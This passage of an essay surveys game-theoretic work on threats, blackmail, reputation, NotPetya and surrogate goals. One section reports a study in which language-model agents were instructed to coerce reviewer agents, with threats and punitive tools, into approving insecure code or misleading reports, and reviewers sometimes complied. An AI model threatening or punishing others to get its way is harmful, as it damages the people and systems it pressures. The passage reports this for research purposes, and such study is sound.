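People have also tried to make the clash itself less damaging. DiGiovanni discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky in which each side starts from the terms it thinks fair and then makes a series of offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until they meet. Neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness, and they avoid a fight. But a bargainer who is confident that the other side will back down may refuse to take part, because the other side will ask for more once it no longer has to fear a fight. The other side could promise not to, but it is hard to verify that it is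 keeping the promise, because that depends on how it would have behaved if he had stayed out.

None of this proves either side right. In mechanical blackmail, refusers go unthreatened because Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who starts his program only if he expects payment. Fiona's theory doesn't make a blackmailer check whether she would pay. Nobody has shown that a capable threatener would check, or that a capable target would pay a threatener who didn't. One participant in the debate, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, was unsure whether it has a good solution even in theory.

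## Whether behaviour can show which kind of agent one faces

If a mayor pays only bosses who would threaten even someone sure to refuse, she has to know whether the boss who has written to her is one of them. She can't take his word for it, because he gains 20 if she believes that he committed blindly. His treatment of other people may not help her either, because a threatener has no need to carry out a threat that works. If all his earlier targets paid, his record shows demands, payments and no harm, whether he was bluffing or would have hurt anyone who refused.

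She may learn more from the list of people who received demands. Suppose she thinks that 10 per cent of threateners are indiscriminate, and that the rest target only people they expect to pay and predict correctly for 95 per cent of people. A targeted blackmailer then writes to only 5 per cent of known refusers, while an indiscriminate threatener writes to all of them. If she is a known refuser and gets a letter, the chance that it came from an indiscriminate threatener rises from 10 to 69 per cent. If she is a known payer, it rises only to 10.5 per cent, because nearly everybody who makes threats would have written to her. Payers would most like to know whether a reputation for refusing would have spared them, but they can learn almost nothing about this from their own letters.

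### What one punishment proves

Suppose the target hears that the threatener has punished somebody for refusing. Some threateners always do this, because they enjoy it or have bound themselves to it. Others are strategic. They would rather not bear the cost, but may punish one refuser to frighten the next target. Let p be the target's belief, before the news, that the threatener always punishes refusal, and let f be the chance that a strategic one would have punished in this case. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief, her new belief is

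p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

Let p, the initial probability that a threatener is the type that always punishes, be 10 per cent, and let f be how often strategic threateners imitate that type. If they always do, f is 1 and seeing a refuser punished leaves the probability at 10 per cent. If they do so a quarter of the time, one punishment raises it to about 31 per cent, a second to 64 per cent and a third to 88 per cent. A single unpunished refusal lowers it to zero, whatever f is.

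Even if the target were certain that harm would follow a refusal, she wouldn't know whether payment would prevent it. She could be facing an unconditional harmer or an agent that always punishes refusal but spares people who comply.

### Why strategic agents imitate

How much a punishment proves therefore depends on f, and two papers from 1982 explain where f comes from. Both start with the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store puzzle, in which possible rivals decide one after another whether to enter a monopolist's markets. Entering is like refusing a demand, and staying out is like complying. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if it enters and the monopolist shares the market, and −0.5 if it enters and the monopolist fights. The monopolist gets more than 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights.

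Selten showed that if everybody is rational and knows the payoffs, the monopolist won't fight early rivals to scare off later ones, though one would expect it to. When it meets the last rival, it has no one left to frighten, so it shares the market. The second-to-last rival can foresee this, so it knows the monopolist would gain nothing by fighting it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, so every rival enters.

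In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) changed one assumption by having rivals think there is a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. A "weak" monopolist with the payoffs above can now gain by fighting, because sharing even once would prove that it is weak. Kreps and Wilson trace the game for a prior belief of 10 per cent that the monopolist is strong. The table gives probabilities calculated from their formulas. Its last two rows assume that the previous rival entered and the monopolist fought it.

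| Rivals left, including this one | Belief that the monopolist is strong | Chance that a weak one would fight | Rival's best choice | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | Stay out | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | Stay out | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | Enter | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | Either | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | Either | 100% |

While many rivals remain, they could not learn from a fight whether the monopolist is strong or weak, because a weak monopolist would fight too. They stay out anyway, so no fight takes place. Rivals can learn from a fight only near the end, when a reputation has few uses left and a weak monopolist often stops pretending to be strong. Even a one-in-a-thousand initial chance that the monopolist is strong keeps rivals out as long as more than ten of them remain.

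Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get a similar result without a monopolist that likes fighting. Their firm always loses by fighting in the short run, but rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. Suppose a rival gets nothing if it is fought, and at least three-quarters as much from staying out as from entering unopposed. If rivals initially put the chance of the fixed rule at about one in a thousand, at most 4 of them will ever test a firm that always fights, however many markets it has. At one in a million the limit is 9, and at one in a billion it is 14. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a firm will rarely have to carry out a credible threat, which means that observers will rarely see one carried out.

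They suggest several reasons why rivals might suspect that the firm follows a fixed rule. The firm might be playing a larger game that the rivals can't see, or it might have bound itself in advance to fight. If it bound itself, the apparently automatic fighter is a strategic agent that made its calculation earlier, like the Baron who gave himself a taste for exposing people. A target could become certain that an agent always punishes and still not know whether it became that way in order to be paid.

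Knowing the agent's type doesn't always help, either. In another of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, two rivals both know that the firm is not an automatic fighter, yet the first stays out. The firm isn't sure what the second rival knows, so it would fight the first to avoid revealing its type to the second. Fighting costs the firm 0.2 and has an even chance of protecting a market worth 1, so it expects to gain 0.3.

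### When holding out is expensive

The monopolist loses little by imitation because its rivals stay out and it doesn't have to fight. An imitator loses more when both sides make demands and each day without agreement leaves both worse off. Abreu and Gul (2000) study this situation in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Two people are dividing a sum, and each may be obstinate, meaning that he always demands the same share, accepts any offer that meets it and rejects anything less. A strategic bargainer first chooses an obstinate type to imitate, and then each side in effect either holds out or gives in completely.

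Suppose each side demands 60 per cent, each has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate, and a delay of one week reduces the value of any share by about 5 per cent. A strategic bargainer could concede and take 40. Waiting a week reduces that by about 2, but she gains 20 if the other side concedes first. She is willing to wait only if the other side concedes at a rate of about 10 per cent a week. In equilibrium, strategic bargainers on both sides give in at that rate, so anyone still holding out is increasingly likely to be obstinate. Each side's belief that the other is obstinate rises from 10 per cent to 20 per cent after seven weeks and 41 per cent after fourteen. It reaches certainty after about twenty-three weeks, by which time every strategic bargainer has given in.

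Stubbornness is informative here because each week of holding out hurts a strategic bargainer, and some of them give in. But like the strong monopolist, Abreu and Gul's obstinate bargainer is not an unconditional harmer, because anyone facing him can end the dispute by meeting his demand.

### Harm that cannot bring in a payment

A target can identify an unconditional harmer only by conduct that a strategic threatener would have no reason to imitate. A strategic threatener wants to be paid, and he wants future targets to see that people who refuse suffer and people who pay don't. He therefore loses by hurting someone who has paid, gains nothing by hurting someone in secret, and can't profit from a demand that nobody can meet.

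Harm after compliance is the most direct evidence that an agent harms unconditionally. Suppose a target thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she faces an unconditional harmer, and that a strategic threatener would hurt a payer only by mistake, one time in fifty. If she hears that a payer has been hurt, she should raise her estimate to about 85 per cent. Harm to a refuser would be much weaker evidence, because strategic threateners often punish refusers too. She should check that the payer met the whole demand and that the same agent did the harm. She should distinguish harm from a broken promise, since a ransomware gang that keeps stolen data after promising to delete it may only want to demand more money.

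Secret harm is harder to find, but experimenters can give people the chance to do it. Ordinary punishment both hurts the offender and tells him that he did wrong, so it could serve either revenge or deterrence. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated the two by letting people pay to punish someone who would never know he had been punished. Such punishment could not teach the offender anything, yet both victims and uninvolved observers used it frequently. Crockett and colleagues conclude that a desire for retribution drives some punishment, independently of any wish to deter.

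If a Baron secretly ruins a refuser's harvest and lets her blame the weather, he isn't trying to frighten anyone. But the people in the experiment were reacting to something the other person had done, so they weren't harming people unconditionally. A Baron like them might not harm a Countess who paid. Secret punishment therefore distinguishes revenge from deterrence, but it doesn't show whether an agent harms only refusers or everybody.

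In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh removed the provocation as well. Two players could each destroy part of the other's money without gaining anything. When some money also disappeared by chance, so that victims couldn't tell whether anyone had acted against them, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions. When victims could tell, players did so in less than 10 per cent. This behaviour is much closer to unconditional harm, although the sums were small and giving people the option to destroy money may tempt them to try it.

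A strategic threatener needs an audience when he punishes, whereas people who destroy money for no gain seem to prefer not to have one. Punishing more when others are watching is therefore some evidence of a plan to deter, but only weak evidence, because people may also respond to an audience out of habit or concern for their image. *Punishment*, a review of research on the subject, describes a game in which people invested more in punishing unhelpful partners when future partners would learn of it, and those future partners were more likely to help them. But it also describes an experiment in which onlookers to an offence punished more when somebody was watching, although they would never play again and had nothing to gain by deterring anyone.

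### NotPetya

The third kind of evidence is a demand that nobody can usefully meet. In June 2017, for example, malicious software spread from Ukraine to computers around the world, locked them and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. It looked like an existing ransomware program called Petya, so analysts who decided it was different called it NotPetya. Within days, many of them concluded that the attackers had never meant to restore anyone's files.

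The payment arrangements drew attention first. Every victim had to send money to the same bitcoin address and then write to a single e-mail account, quoting a long code from the screen. The e-mail provider closed the account on the day of the attack, so victims could no longer ask for a key. This made paying pointless, but it was weak evidence of the attackers' intentions because the provider had closed the account. Relying on one account was careless, but inexperienced criminals could have made the same mistake.

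The code on the screen was stronger evidence. In ordinary ransomware of this type, that code contains the information the attacker needs to work out the victim's key. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that the code NotPetya displayed was random data, so the attackers could not have used it to unlock a disk even if they had wanted to help and the e-mail account had stayed open. This was not quite proof, because a programming mistake could have produced the same fault.

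A mistake was harder to believe because the rest of the software worked so well. The attackers had got into the update system of an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, and NotPetya spread very efficiently once inside a network. People who could do that could presumably have built a working payment system, as much less capable gangs had done. The attack also came the day before a Ukrainian public holiday, and it brought in only about $10,000, while later estimates put the damage in the billions. In February 2018 the British and American governments attributed it to the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

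A company's files would stay locked after the NotPetya attack whether or not it paid, so for that company NotPetya was an unconditional harmer. The attackers may still have had a strategic purpose, such as putting pressure on Ukraine, but no victim could satisfy that purpose by paying the $300 ransom or doing anything else.

NotPetya also shows imitation in the opposite direction from the 1982 models, in which a strategic agent pretends that it would punish anyone who defied it. The NotPetya attacker would have done the harm anyway but pretended to be after money, which took only a ransom note and probably helped to hide who was responsible. It is easier for such an agent to imitate a blackmailer than for a blackmailer to imitate it by harming people who pay. A target can therefore learn a lot from a payment system that doesn't work, but much less from one that appears to.

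### Changes in what targets do

None of this evidence distinguishes a targeted blackmailer from an indiscriminate threatener, because both spare people who pay. To tell them apart, one has to see what happens when a target's policy changes. If a group of people become known for refusing and stop receiving demands while everyone else still gets them, the threatener is probably choosing his targets. If the demands continue, he may be indiscriminate, he may not have noticed the change, or, like the crime boss, he may still be making enough money from the group to keep writing to all of them.

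So a fall in threats is better evidence than no fall, provided nothing else changed at the same time. A police raid or the threatener's retirement would also reduce the number of threats. The best test would randomly assign some people to announce that they will never pay, then compare the demands they receive with those sent to everyone else. Few people would volunteer if refusing to pay could ruin them.

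The chain-store table suggests another test, based on punishment rather than the choice of targets. A weak monopolist fights less often as the number of remaining rivals falls, and never fights the last one. A blackmailer who is about to leave the country for good likewise has no use for a reputation. If he still takes the trouble to punish the last person who refuses him, he probably wants to, or has bound himself to do it. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, so imitation should also be less common among people who make only a few threats. But outsiders seldom know which threat will be the last, and the blackmailer himself may not be sure.

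### Coercion between AI agents

Experimenters who build the setting can observe agents in any situation they create, including ones where nobody else is watching. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied whether AI agents based on large language models could persuade, deceive or coerce one another. In three of their settings, one agent asks another to approve insecure computer code, a misleading scientific report or a plan that breaks privacy rules. In the coercion runs, the researchers told the first agent to use coercive threats to get approval, and gave it tools to file complaints against the reviewing agent or damage the career of a named, fictional person.

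Smith and colleagues define a conditional threat as a statement that the reviewer's own role, record, authority or standing will suffer if it doesn't approve. Another language model read the conversations and marked such statements in 54 per cent of the 10,800 coercion runs. People who checked a sample of conversations from across the study agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time on the broader question of whether an agent had expressed any threat. When two people read the same conversation, they agreed 77 per cent of the time.

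The other measure is demonstrative punishment, in which the agent uses a tool to cause immediate harm and so shows its capability and intent before threatening something worse. This definition depends on what the agent is trying to show, but the count includes every run in which the log records at least one use of a punitive tool, which comes to 65 per cent. The difference affects the results for two of the six models tested, both versions of Anthropic's Claude. They hardly ever made a threat in these settings, but each used a punitive tool in about a quarter of its runs, almost always to record that the review was holding up a software release. Smith and colleagues call this a routine step that is "at most ambiguously coercive".

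The study was designed to measure how well agents use coercive tools, and it can't show why they use them. An agent that threatens when told to may simply be following instructions. The runs without that instruction don't provide a comparison, because those agents lacked the punitive tools. Coercion runs also end as soon as the reviewer approves, so they can't show whether the agent would have gone on to harm a reviewer that complied. The reviewer receives an alert whenever the other agent files a record, which rules out secret harm. The researchers also assigned each agent its reviewer, so the study can't show whether agents would choose reviewers likely to give in.

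Refusals to coerce may be better evidence about the models, because a refusal goes against the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95 per cent of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 26 per cent, while the other four models refused in 3 per cent or fewer. The checkers disputed many of the refusals counted by the marking model, so Smith and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits. A refusal shows that a model has some resistance to making threats on request, but not what it would do if a threat served a goal of its own.

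The reviewers' motives are equally hard to determine. They approved the work after receiving a threat in 943 runs. In almost all of these, they approved either in their first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. Their approval messages mention the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences, but none of these sentences gives either as a reason for approving. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have convinced the reviewers, or that the arguments may have allowed them to give in to the threats without appearing to.

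The researchers could learn more about the agents making the threats by changing the design in a few ways. They could give an agent the goal and the tools without telling it to coerce, keep the tools working after the reviewer approves, and let it file some complaints that the reviewer never hears about. They could also tell it beforehand that certain reviewers never change their decisions. An agent that threatened only the other reviewers would be choosing its targets by how it expected them to respond. One that threatened them all might be indiscriminate, or it might not have believed what the researchers told it.

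## Whether a target can do without the distinction

A target who can't tell what kind of agent has threatened her might look for a reply that does reasonably well against every kind. Writers on decision-theory forums have suggested two. She could give in only some of the time, at a rate that leaves a threatener worse off than if he had dealt with her fairly. Or she could come to care about something harmless, so that threateners target that instead.

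### Giving in most of the time

The idea of giving in at random comes from the ultimatum game. Suppose the players are splitting $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts anything, a proposer who knows this will offer $1 and keep $9. If she rejects everything below $5, he does best by offering $5, but she gets nothing whenever a proposer offers less by mistake or because he has a different idea of fairness.

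The *Planecrash* rule lies between these extremes. If he offers x and she accepts with probability p, he expects p(10 − x). She wants this to be less than the 5 he would get from a fair offer, so she chooses

p < 5/(10 − x).

If he offers $4, she accepts just under five times in six (about 83 per cent) and expects about $3.33. If he offers $1, she accepts just under five times in nine and expects about 56 cents. She goes slightly further below these limits for greedier offers, so he always does worse by asking for more. One reader considered having her accept 40 per cent of $4 offers and 10 per cent of $1 offers, matching the share offered. That rule also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but she would reject half of the fair offers too.

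A later forum post applied the rule to threats, using the game of Chicken. If both drivers go straight, each loses 100. If one swerves, the other gets 5 and the one who swerved loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each, and the post takes this as the fair outcome. Now suppose that one driver has committed himself to going straight. If the other swerves with probability s, he expects

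5s − 100(1 − s) = 105s − 100,

which is less than 2 if s is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. So she swerves 97 per cent of the time. He then expects 1.85 and would have done better to agree to the coin toss. She expects to lose 3.97, which is far better than the 100 she would lose by never swerving.

### Stones and boulders

The post gives the same advice for an opponent who is effectively a stone with "Threat" written on it, even if nothing the target does seems to affect the stone. Its reason is that people who respond only to what an opponent does, and not to how he works inside, will have fewer stones thrown at them.

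That is no reason to risk hitting a boulder that nobody threw. A driver who always swerves for natural boulders loses 1 each time. If she swerves 97 per cent of the time, she loses 3.97 on average, so the rule makes her lose an extra 2.97 per boulder and deters nobody. The post's author explained that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. He exempted natural boulders because of their origin, so his rule still relies partly on the distinction.

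Even so, the rule makes mistakes much less harmful. Suppose everything a driver meets is either a boulder or another driver who knows her policy and will go straight only if that gives a higher payoff than the coin toss. The table gives her average payoff per encounter.

| Her policy towards anything that won't swerve | 1% boulders | 10% boulders | 60% boulders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
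| Never swerve | 0.98 | −8.20 | −59.20 |
| Swerve 97% of the time | 1.94 | 1.40 | −1.58 |
| Always swerve for boulders, 97% for drivers | 1.97 | 1.70 | 0.20 |

Never swerving is worse than always swerving once boulders make up about 3 per cent of encounters. The 97 per cent rule is better than always swerving until boulders make up about half. If one encounter in ten is with a boulder, a driver who can recognise boulders gains only 0.3 per encounter over one who can't.

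### When the harm is cheap

The rule suits the game of Chicken because a crash hurts both drivers equally. It also suits the Countess, who can deter the Baron by refusing one demand in ten, but not the mayor, who has to refuse the crime boss nearly every time. The table compares the target's expected loss under the rule with her loss if she knew which kind of agent she faced. In the table, the mayor pays one time in 25.

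| Agent | Baron's payoffs: agent known | Baron's payoffs: rule | Boss's payoffs: agent known | Boss's payoffs: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted blackmailer who knows her policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate threatener | 10 | 19 | 10 | 96.4 |
| Unconditional harmer who asks for money | 100 | 109 | 100 | 100.4 |

With the Baron's payoffs, the Countess loses at most 9 by not knowing which kind of threatener she faces. With the boss's payoffs, a mayor who applies the rule to an indiscriminate threatener loses 86.4 more than she needs to, which leaves her nearly as badly off as if she always refused. She therefore has much to gain from knowing which kind of boss she faces.

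The rule also requires the target to know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose the driver threatening her in Chicken has an armoured car and would lose only 10 in a crash. If she swerves 97 per cent of the time, he expects 4.55 from going straight, so her policy rewards him for threatening her. To deter him, she must swerve less than 80 per cent of the time, and if he goes straight anyway, she loses about 20.8 on average. The post advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all. A reader pointed out that a target who followed this advice when all she could see was a stone would drive straight into it.

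A target has to separate threats from warnings before she can use the rule. If a bank would rather repossess a house than let the owner stay without paying, it gains from demanding payment even if she always refuses, so she can't make the demand unprofitable by paying less often. If she applied the rule mechanically, she would never pay her mortgage. Another reader raised this case, and the post's author agreed that the bank isn't making a threat.

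Finally, the two sides may disagree about what is fair. If the proposer honestly thinks he deserves $6 and the responder thinks she deserves $5, they lose slightly more than one deal in six. That is tolerable for a $1 disagreement, but a reader worried that in more complicated negotiations the losses could be almost as bad as those from never giving in. The responder could revise her idea of fairness after many rejections, but then a stubborn opponent could exploit her.

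Even the coin toss in Chicken is open to dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss as an improvement. In the post's game, each would be giving up the payoff of 5 they expect for a coin toss worth 2.

### Giving threateners something harmless to aim at

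Surrogate goals are meant to make threats less harmful without requiring anyone to agree on what is fair. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), imagines that Alice, who fears death threats from Bob, changes her goals so that she cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently arrived at something similar.

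The Countess could do the same by coming to care about the Baron burning his own money. Suppose she pays 95 per cent of the time when he threatens to expose her, and he would lose 100 by exposing her. If he instead threatens to burn something worth 100 to him, and she responds just as she would to a threat of exposure, his expected gain is still 4.5. Her expected loss, measured by what she originally cared about, falls from 14.5 to 9.5, because she still loses the hush money when she pays but isn't hurt when he burns his money. If he would lose slightly less by burning the money than by exposing her, he has a reason to switch.

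This works against anyone who harms the target only as a means of getting paid, whether he selects his victims or threatens everyone. But an indiscriminate threatener who posts the same printed letter to every countess won't notice that one of them has a surrogate goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) describes a similar problem in a fist fight. Your opponent aims at your face because people generally dislike being hit there, not because he has studied you. If you claim to mind a light tap on the chest more, he has little reason to believe you. A surrogate goal might therefore have to be common in the population before an indiscriminate threatener would take it into account.

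An unconditional harmer has no reason to switch targets. The man who enjoys blowing up cars won't settle for burning banknotes, and a landslide can't choose what it hits. A Baron who has already given himself a taste for exposing people who refuse him has no reason to switch either, because he gains 20 by exposing the Countess and would lose 100 by burning his money. If he had known about her surrogate goal earlier, he could have acquired a taste for burning money instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent severe conflict between AI systems, suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments about how to bargain.

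A surrogate goal needn't leave the Countess worse off when she meets an unconditional harmer, since she can respond to him as she would have without it. In this respect it is safer than the probabilistic rule, under which she pays him nine times in ten and gets nothing in return.

### Making the new goal believable

The Baron will switch only if he believes the Countess really has changed. If she spends nothing on preventing people from burning money in everyday life, he sees no evidence that she minds it, but if she does spend something, the new goal interferes with her old ones. Baumann notes that once she has made the change, she also has an incentive to keep it secret, because people who know can use it against her. It is easier to announce the change beforehand.

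She can compensate the Baron for his doubts by reducing what the harmless threat costs him to carry out, but the reduction may have to be large. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she is only pretending and will ignore a threat to burn money. He then expects her to pay about 90 per cent of the time instead of 95, and he will switch to that threat only if burning the money costs him less than about 46, compared with 100 for exposing her. Once he has no doubts, the lower cost makes threats more attractive. At a cost of 46 instead of 100, a threat is worth making when the chance of payment is above about 82 per cent, instead of 91.

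Making the harmless threat too expensive is also risky. Baumann warns that threateners who lose by the change may punish people for adopting surrogate goals, by harming what those people originally cared about. He therefore wants a surrogate goal to make threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to arrange when the price of platinum can change and threateners know their own costs better than the target does.

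### The temptation to be braver

A target with a surrogate goal has less to fear from refusing, so she may start to refuse more often. In a forum discussion, a merchant promises that his caravan will treat bandits with toy guns as though the guns were real. If the bandits use toy guns, he gets 9 when the caravan resists and 4 when it gives in. If they use real guns, he gets −2 when it resists and 3 when it gives in. Once more than half of the bandits have switched to toy guns, he would want the caravan to resist everyone, and bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns.

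One participant replied that the merchant should commit to behaving as he would have if toy guns had never been an option. The objector agreed that this would solve the problem but didn't see how anyone could make such a commitment, because a world without toy guns might have differed in so many other ways. Another participant suggested that people could hire lawyers and pay them as if the surrogate losses were real. This would give the lawyers no reason to be reckless, but a client could still choose a more aggressive lawyer than usual.

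The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two promises that a target might make. She might promise that her demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part in the scheme, or that they are what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Someone who asks for 60 per cent of a sum whether or not the other side takes part keeps the first promise, but she breaks the second if she would have asked for only 50 per cent had she known the other side would stay out. The Center's researchers consider it an open question which promise the other side needs.

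Two sides that can both make binding commitments have another option. Sauerberg and Oesterheld start from a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra move, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so the second player would normally never use it. In their scheme, the players first promise to carry out real actions and payments that depend on what both of them write down, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve".

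| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. In the other cases, the second player concedes and the first pays her part of the 8. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither player has a reason to play differently, and neither ends up worse off, whatever they would have done. They don't need to agree on who would have won. But the other side has to sign, so these terms can't be used with a boulder. An agent who wants the crash for its own sake has different payoffs from those in the table and no reason to accept the terms.

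### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could respond to harmless threats as they would to real ones. The surrogate goal was to prevent other people from burning their own money. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version.

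Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate prompts, which had the model decide whether the text contained a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth was the same as the third, but with fine-tuning for the rewriting step. They kept the steps separate partly because a model that knew no real harm would follow might be less willing to give in, which is the same temptation the merchant faced.

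For each scenario, they compared how often the altered model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model had given in to the ordinary one, sampling 20 responses each time. They averaged the squared differences, correcting for chance variation. To check for side effects, they used 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
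|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing, over 10% if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three separate steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method and fine-tuning also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 did not do much worse on those tests, but Claude 3 Opus did on some of them, apparently because it refused to answer more often. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

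These results are encouraging about the target's side of the arrangement, though the models are now old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and in the three-step method it refused so many rewriting requests that they got valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They also had to write instructions to make the models' default responses more varied, because some models never gave in and others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can copy its response from one threat to another, not whether the original response was sensible.

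The models could only give in or refuse. A real restaurant owner might answer rumours with advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be when someone threatens to burn money. The experiment also had no threateners who could choose which threat to make, so it can't show whether they would switch to the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

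An agent with a surrogate goal still has to distinguish threats from other dangers. Some of the scenarios without a threat were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with money inside. If the agent mistakes the fire for blackmail, it may waste effort on saving the banknotes. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat, but this requires reliably telling threats from trade, which he considers quite difficult. Still, wasting some effort on banknotes does much less harm than refusing an indiscriminate threatener or driving into a boulder.

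Baumann also notes that a target can combine a surrogate goal with other defences. Suppose the Countess adopts a surrogate goal and refuses one demand in ten, whether the Baron threatens to expose her or to burn his money. A Baron who takes her policy into account still expects to lose 1 by threatening her, so he doesn't. If an indiscriminate threatener threatens to burn money anyway, she loses 9 on average instead of 19. She still loses 109 to an unconditional harmer who asks for money, and she can avoid losing 9 of that only by recognising him.
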